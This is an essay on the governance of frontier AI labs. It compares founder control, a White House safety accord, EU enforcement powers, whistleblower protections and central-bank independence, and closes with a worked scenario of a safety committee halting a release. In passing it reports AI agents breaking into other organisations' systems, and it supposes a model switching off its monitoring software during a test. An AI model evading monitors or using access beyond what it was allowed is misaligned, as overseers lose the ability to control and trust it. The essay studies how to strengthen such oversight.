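### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

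Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Google agreed at the time to set up an ethics board but never published its membership. The founders then spent years negotiating for legal independence. In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal that their proposals included a structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought one company should not control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks, and Hassabis told the staff in April 2021. A panel of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

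The founders had little formal authority to insist, because they had already sold the company. DeepMind also depended on money from Google, which had waived about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt in 2019. The founders could have threatened to leave, but they would have needed billions of dollars and a new source of computing power. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group and put Hassabis in charge of both. He may have great influence over what Google releases, but he has no separate board or charter to protect that influence. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control its parent company, Alphabet, with slightly more than half the votes.

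Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, and a dual-class structure gives Elon Musk significant voting power at SpaceX, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. SpaceX became an AI developer when it merged with Musk's xAI in February 2026. Directors at such companies can advise, object or resign, but they cannot safely overrule the founder.

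Founder control has one advantage for safety. A founder could delay a dangerous model even as the share price fell, because investors could not vote him out. At OpenAI or Anthropic, a similar decision might need the support of several bodies. The drawback is that nobody inside Meta can compel Zuckerberg to delay a model he prefers to release. Staff and suppliers can still threaten to leave, so pressure from an informal elite network may be the only internal check on such a founder.

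### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the leading American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, making voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

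An auditor could help a board considerably, because directors would no longer have to rely on executives for all their information. But an auditor whom the chief executive can replace, and who reports only to management, would add little to what directors already receive. A safety team has the same weakness if its members depend on the chief executive for their jobs.

No law requires the companies to keep these promises, but the administration controls export licences and government contracts, so a company that breaks them could still lose business. Such informal pressure can also favour executives. Nvidia is one of the six companies, and its chief executive had just got his job back with the president's help. A government that wants a company to succeed may be reluctant to draw attention to a bad audit.

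### The European Commission

The European Commission has the broadest legal powers over AI models of any body discussed here. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce it, restrict the model's sale in the EU or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

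The fines are large enough to matter but would not threaten a leading laboratory's survival. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. A full year at that rate would bring in about $67 billion, and a 3% fine would be about $2 billion. Losing access to the European market could cost a company far more.

The Commission has begun to use the milder powers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. By then the Commission had not announced a fine or a restriction on any model. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research and testing covers these incidents. If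 they are right, the Commission has a gap like the one at OpenAI's safety committee, because its clearest powers apply to models on the market and the worst known incident happened before release.

AI companies can't appoint or replace the Commission, but it is still open to informal pressure. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. A developer can also keep its newest models out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024. European businesses that rely on the developer's models would then have a reason to lobby for gentler enforcement.

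### Powers in use and powers on paper

| Overseer | Main formal power | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Delay or halt a release | Two formal delays, no known permanent halt |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoint and remove the company's directors | Appointments, no known removal |
| California and Delaware attorneys general | Advance notice of major changes, supervision of the charity | Won the 2025 commitments, no known enforcement action since |
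| Anthropic's trust | Elect and remove four of seven directors | Appointments, no known removal |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Still to be defined | None; due by 31 December |
| European Commission | Evaluate models, restrict sales, fine developers | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |

The overseers have mostly used powers that nobody powerful had a strong reason to resist. Appointing a respected director pleases almost everyone, and a company can tolerate a short delay. The attorneys general are a partial exception, because their pressure led OpenAI to abandon its original plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. They could hold up a transaction that OpenAI badly wanted, whereas a board that dismisses a chief executive has to keep the company running while it defends its decision.

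OpenAI's plans to go public, reportedly in 2027 or sooner, could create a harder test. If the Safety and Security Committee halted a major model shortly before the offering, investors, employees with shares and the company's banks would lose money from the delay. The directors who sit on both boards would face that pressure as overseers of the company, and they would also vote on the committee's future.

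## Designing oversight that holds under pressure

Market Basket's directors prepared for months before they dismissed Arthur T. Demoulas a second time, and the stores stayed open. Other overseers could write similar preparations into their rules before anyone threatens to leave. Some would give an overseer better grounds for its decision, and others would make the decision easier to stand by. AI laboratories have not tested most of them in a crisis, so what they would have changed in November 2023 is a matter of judgement.

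### Getting the facts first

An overseer without its own staff has to ask the people it supervises for facts, and sometimes for legal advice. It would be safer with its own lawyer, a few investigators and a budget that the chief executive cannot cut. In November 2023, such a lawyer could have quickly challenged the advice that Helen Toner had to resign. Investigators could have spent the previous summer checking which models had gone through safety review.

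Ten such people at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, which is very little for a leading laboratory. The greater drawback is that executives may disclose less to a body with investigators, as Adams and Ferreira's theory predicts. An overseer should also use different firms for legal advice and for investigations, which Market Basket's directors did not do.

OpenAI's directors could also have required separate confirmation of each accusation in Sutskever's memorandum from two people with direct knowledge, or from one such person and a record. Under that rule, they could have used the accusation about missing GPT-4 approvals, but not the second-hand story about Y Combinator.

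Such checks take more interviews, and any interview could alert the executive. If each has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 14% for three interviews and 40% for ten. Directors should therefore start with documents and question only the most important witnesses, as late as they can. Even then, two witnesses may both be repeating what a third person told them. A strict standard of proof would also protect an executive who leaves few records.

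### Staff reports and California's SB 53

Directors also need employees who are willing to report problems. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has legally protected some of them since January 2026. According to the text published by FindLaw, a developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a breach of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

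Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. Anyone who makes a report gets monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, except for anyone accused in a report. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that their report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

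OpenAI's outside directors could have learned about the GPT-4 test in India through such a channel in late 2022. The Act would have covered the report if OpenAI had published a safety framework requiring approval for such tests, because failing to follow the framework breaches the Act. It would not have covered most of Murati's complaints about Altman's management.

The protections are narrow, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents are protected if they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, and it is unclear which employees that covers. Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000,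 or 0.002% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large", although an employee can also sue for damages.

The Act also lets employees report only to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, and it is unclear whether a member of a board's safety committee would count. A laboratory could close this gap by promising in employment contracts that staff may speak to the committee and to named evaluators.

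A quarterly report may also arrive too late. At OpenAI in 2026, about two months passed between the first sign that agents were exchanging messages and the break-in at Hugging Face. Urgent reports should therefore go to the committee the same day. The committee would then receive some false alarms and personal grievances. Anonymity would also offer little protection to someone reporting on a test that only four people knew about.

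### Making departures less damaging

#### A successor who has done the job

A board can weaken a chief executive's threat to leave by choosing a successor beforehand and testing the handover. For example, the chief executive could take two weeks' leave while the successor ran the company, with control of the payroll, the cloud accounts and the press office. The directors would learn which decisions stalled and which managers waited for the chief executive to return.

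Murati was the obvious successor in 2023, but a plan that relied on her would have failed when she signed the staff letter, so the directors also needed someone else ready. Naming a successor also carries risks, because colleagues who lose out may leave and a jealous chief executive may force the successor out.

A capable stand-in may also not be enough. On 17 November 2026, *Nvidia's tutorial on genuine good governance*, by Henriques (2026) and two Yale colleagues, praised Colette Kress's handling of the earnings call and took the results as proof that Nvidia did not need Jensen Huang. The board announced Huang's return six days later.

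#### Share sales and computing power

OpenAI's staff would have had less reason to leave in 2023 if Thrive had been bound to buy their shares regardless of who ran the company. A share sale contract could require the buyer to complete the purchase even if the leadership changes, and whatever a safety committee decides about a release. A cloud contract could guarantee computing power for a year after any change of leadership.

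Buyers would want a discount for such a promise. If they see a 5% chance that the chief executive will leave, and expect the shares to lose 40% of their value if that happens, they should offer about 2% less. On a $1 billion sale, that would cost the staff $20 million. The promise would be worth little if the contract also let the buyer withdraw when the business seriously deteriorated, since a mass resignation would surely qualify.

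Contracts could not easily have stopped Microsoft from offering everyone a job. An investor's promise not to recruit a company's staff may break competition law, and California strongly protects people's freedom to change employers.

#### Powers short of dismissal

Dismissing someone threatens everyone who depends on them. An overseer that can delay a release, restrict a project or order another test can deal with smaller problems with less disruption.

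AI laboratories can tolerate some delay. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But Amodei supported this delay, so it does not show how Anthropic would react to one he opposed.

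In November 2023 OpenAI's directors could have taken over release decisions from Altman for 90 days while a law firm investigated. They could also have suspended him on full pay, as Market Basket's board later did with Demoulas. Either step would have given the staff less to protest about, but it would also have given Altman time to organise, which Sutskever feared. Limited powers are better suited to doubts about a model than to doubts about the chief executive, because delaying a release does not resolve the directors' distrust of the person in charge.

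### Giving reasons and recording calls

An overseer should be ready to publish its decision within hours, along with the main facts behind it and what evidence would change its mind. In 2023 OpenAI's directors could have cited the missing safety approvals and named a law firm that would hear Altman's side. Employees would then have known what he was accused of, though some would still have wanted him back.

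A detailed statement carries legal risks and can reveal a weakness to attackers. It also won't persuade people who have a lot to lose, as the 2014 walkout at Market Basket showed. But saying in advance what would justify a reversal makes it easier to tell later whether the overseer learned something new or gave in. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in 2023, it said he had not been consistently candid but did not say what could restore its trust, so outsiders could not judge whether his return was justified on those grounds.

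During a crisis, each member would record in a contact log who had called, what they wanted and what financial interest they had. The log would preserve the kind of evidence that, in OpenAI's case, emerged only through Musk's lawsuit. An independent secretary could publish it after 90 days. The members might notice that five separate appeals had come from investors in the same share sale, and callers who expected publicity might be more careful about making threats. At Nvidia, a log could have settled whether Trump joined the directors' Sunday meeting.

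Some people with useful warnings will not call if they expect their names to be published. A directors' log is also easy to evade. Many of the important conversations in 2023 were among Altman, Microsoft and the staff, so they would not have appeared in it.

### Backing from government

A regulator or attorney general can make the other parties wait. OpenAI's nonprofit must now give California 21 days' notice before certain changes. That requirement could also cover replacing directors soon after they dismiss a chief executive. Even with such a rule in 2023, employees could still have left for Microsoft during the three weeks, so a delay like this protects the directors' seats better than it protects the company.

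Officials also need the power and the staff to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate models before release. The agency could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the agency missed the deadline for finishing its evaluation, so an understaffed agency would delay releases very little.

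Strong but unpredictable intervention is a different risk. In June 2026 the Trump administration kept Anthropic's Fable model offline for at least a week. It said Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed a way around the model's safeguards, but Mowshowitz considered such a fix impossible (*AI #173*). That month, AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation called his improvised restrictions worse than anything President Biden had proposed, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). A safety committee could not plan around an ally with such unpredictable standards.

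#### Amodei's proposals

Amodei wants Congress to put such powers into law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a bill based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier of AI. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases.

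Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a laboratory with much the same access as employees. They could give directors information that has not passed through the chief executive. An evaluator at OpenAI might have noticed the GPT-4 test in India. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Evaluators would be freer to report bad news if no one but the safety committee could dismiss them.

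If the government could block releases, a safety committee would face less pressure from investors and staff. Replacing the committee would no longer get a blocked model released, so they would lobby the government instead.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but companies making many small, custom models cannot. The arithmetic supports him if the rules apply to everyone. A $20 million compliance bill would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its recent rate, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million.

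Lawmakers can avoid most of this problem by exempting small developers. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify, which an exemption based on size might leave unregulated.

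Other critics think Amodei is asking for too little. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to his comparison between METR's monitoring of Anthropic and bank supervision, because bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market launch. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown.

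Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to check who would benefit from each rule, but it does not make the rules wrong. A power to block Anthropic's own models would be an odd thing to seek purely for profit. Karpf's point about penalties addressed the September essay, and the November proposal partly answers it. But by early December, Congress had passed none of the proposed rules.

### What central banks show

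Many central banks are built to resist political pressure. Low interest rates are popular before an election, but any inflation they cause comes later, so many countries leave rate decisions to officials whom politicians cannot easily overrule. In the United States, the governors of the Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only "for cause". The Fed pays its costs from its own income. It publishes a short explanation with each interest-rate decision and names any member who dissented.

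Such a law does not guarantee independence in practice. In a 1992 study of 72 countries, the economists Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where how often central bank governors lost their jobs was a better predictor of inflation.

#### Drechsel's study of presidents and the Fed

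In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, the economist Thomas Drechsel (2026) searched presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials. They lasted 53 minutes on average, and 92% were with the chair. Although the Fed's legal protections were broadly similar, Richard Nixon had 160 such contacts, while there were only six during Bill Clinton's administration.

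A president may contact the Fed for advice in a recession, so the number of contacts does not measure pressure. Drechsel therefore relied on one well-documented episode, in which Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, his friend and the Fed's chair, to lower interest rates before the 1972 election. Burns reportedly gave in. The two met or spoke 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971.

Drechsel put the contacts into a structural vector autoregression, a set of equations that relates each quarter's economic data to those of earlier quarters. Shocks are the movements that past data cannot explain. Drechsel defined a political pressure shock as one in which contacts rose, interest rates fell and prices rose, and required the shock to be the main cause of the jump in contacts in late 1971. The method therefore assumes that prices rise at first, and the findings concern how far and for how long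 they rise.

A shock that added ten contacts in a quarter initially lowered interest rates by one percentage point, and prices were about 4% higher after several years. Six months of pressure half as intense as Nixon's, or about 17 contacts in total, would raise prices by about 7% over a decade. Drechsel found little sign that the pressure increased economic output, and unemployment did not change.

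Much else happened in 1971, including the suspension of the Bretton Woods exchange-rate system. When Drechsel left out the contacts and looked for any inflationary shock that year, prices rose only briefly. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s gave results similar to the original ones. But the schedules miss pressure through the press, Congress or other officials, and the estimates of pressure are very uncertain outside the 1960s and 1970s.

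Burns had the legal right to refuse Nixon, but he gave in to his friend anyway. Pressure raised people's expectations of inflation much more than an ordinary interest-rate cut did. Drechsel attributes this partly to the public being able to see the contacts. The later loss of credibility is a large part of the harm an overseer suffers by yielding, and Drechsel's study is one of the few attempts to measure something like it.

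#### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

Presidential pressure on the Fed became much more open after the period Drechsel's data cover. Throughout 2025 Donald Trump demanded lower interest rates and talked of removing Jerome Powell, the chair. On 25 August he announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, a governor, over alleged false statements in mortgage applications, which she denied. No president had removed a Fed governor before. A federal judge blocked the dismissal on 9 September, and Cook voted on interest rates the following week. The Supreme Court let her stay while it considered the case, and it heard arguments in January 2026.

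On 11 January Powell revealed that the Justice Department had served the Fed with subpoenas over his testimony to Congress about building renovations. He said publicly that the real reason was the Fed's refusal to set interest rates as the president wished. All the living former chairs, including Ben Bernanke, who is now an Anthropic trustee, defended the Fed. The Republican senator Thom Tillis promised to oppose any nominee to the Fed until the matter was resolved. Later that month the Fed left interest rates unchanged.

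Legal protection helped Cook because a court acted within about two weeks and she kept her vote in the meantime. A laboratory could adopt the same rule for its overseers, define "cause" precisely and pay their legal costs. These protections matter because an accusation against one member can succeed where an attack on the whole body cannot. The reaction to Powell's statement shows that an informal elite network can defend an overseer. OpenAI's directors had no comparable group ready to speak for them, and had given potential supporters very little information.

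### When the overseer is wrong

Every measure that protects good overseers also protects bad ones. The Fed kept interest rates near zero until March 2022, when inflation was close to 8%, because its officials had expected high inflation to be temporary. A safety committee could block a useful medical model because of a faulty test. Its members might be too close to the company, or to a movement with fixed ideas about AI, and neither the public nor the shareholders could vote them out.

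Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should insulate an agency only if they can give it a clear goal and monitor its progress. Inflation figures come out every month, but there is no comparable measure of whether a model is safe enough to release. The case for insulating a safety committee is therefore weaker than for a central bank, and the committee's powers should be easier to challenge.

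Limiting the committee to safety decisions would reduce the damage it could do. It could halt a release or restrict a dangerous experiment, but not set prices or choose the chief executive. Under that rule, OpenAI's directors in 2023 would have had to separate their worries about safety reviews from their complaints about Altman's management. An ordinary board would have handled the management complaints. The boundary would be hard to draw, since a chief executive who misleads the committee is both a safety problem and a management problem.

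Fixed terms would limit how long a poor overseer could stay. A single term of six years, with no reappointment and no job at the company for two years afterwards, would also remove the main rewards for pleasing executives. But technical knowledge may go out of date in much less than six years, so a committee would need to replace some members every year or two.

Court review would let the company challenge a committee that exceeded its powers, ignored the evidence or had a conflict of interest. A judge would not have to decide whether a model was safe. But ordinary lawsuits are too slow. The Delaware ruling on Demoulas came more than seven months after his dismissal, and competitors would overtake a blocked model in that time. The parties could instead agree on a specialist panel that must rule within ten days, with the halt in force until then.

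Henriques and the other Yale researchers doubt that boards need structural reforms of this kind. They blamed Nvidia's troubles on poor judgement and poor oversight, and dismissed remedies such as an independent chair as irrelevant clichés. Burns's surrender supports them up to a point, since he had good legal protection and did not use it. But rules can make a decision less dependent on courage. Cook, for example, could keep voting while the courts considered her case without having to persuade anyone to let her.

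### A halted release under two designs

An invented example shows how the measures might work together. A laboratory plans to release a model on Thursday and expects it to earn $400 million a month. Employees are due to sell shares two weeks later. In one test the model switched off the software monitoring it, but the chief executive left this out of her report to the safety committee. An engineer told a committee member about the test. The committee has the legal power to halt any release, and it halts this one on Tuesday morning.

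| Time | Weak design | Strong design |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | The committee halts the release indefinitely, citing "safety concerns". Its only evidence is the engineer's message. | The committee halts the release for 14 days. Its investigator has repeated the test, and a second engineer has confirmed the first result. It publishes the finding and what would clear the model, and notifies the regulator. |
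| 11 a.m. | The main investor tells staff that the share sale is off. | The investor complains, but its contract obliges it to buy. A member logs the call. |
| 2 p.m. | The company's lawyer, who reports to the chief executive, warns members that shareholders could sue them personally. | The committee's own lawyer explains why members who act on evidence have little to fear. |
| 6 p.m. | The chief executive threatens to resign, and a rival offers jobs to the whole staff. | The same happens, but a deputy who ran the company for two weeks in the spring agrees to take over if necessary. |
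| 11 p.m. | 60% of employees have signed a letter demanding that the committee resign. The engineer refuses to speak publicly. | 20% have signed. Many others have read about the failed test and know their shares will sell. |
| Wednesday, 10 a.m. | A government official phones two members and tells them the model is harmless. | The official phones, and the committee logs the call and asks for a written finding with reasons. |
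| 3 p.m. | The committee lifts the halt. | The halt stands, and a second round of tests begins. |

The inequality for holding and yielding explains the different endings. Suppose the weak committee scores the harm to its mission at 50 if it holds and there is a mass departure, 6 if it holds and the threat is empty, and 28 if it yields. It should yield if it thinks the chance of a mass departure is above (28 − 6) ÷ (50 − 6), or 50%. It may well put the chance above 50% once 60% of the staff have signed.

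With a deputy ready and the computing power secure, a mass departure might score only 30 and an empty threat 4. The threshold then rises to (28 − 4) ÷ (30 − 4), or about 92%. A letter from a fifth of the staff is far from enough to convince the committee that a mass departure is that likely.

The strong design could still fail if the deputy changed sides overnight, as Murati did, or if the official hinted that the company's next export licence depended on the release. If the chief executive also controlled most of the votes, she might be able to replace the committee once any standstill ended.

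The committee might also be wrong about the model. Suppose the engineers find on the following Wednesday that the monitoring software switched off because of a fault in the software itself. The investigator confirms this, the model passes a new test, and the committee allows its release on Friday, eight days late. The delay costs about $107 million in revenue. The model was just as harmless under the weak design, but that committee did not know this when it gave in. Under the strong design, the committee also asks the full board to find out why the chief executive left the failed test out of her report.
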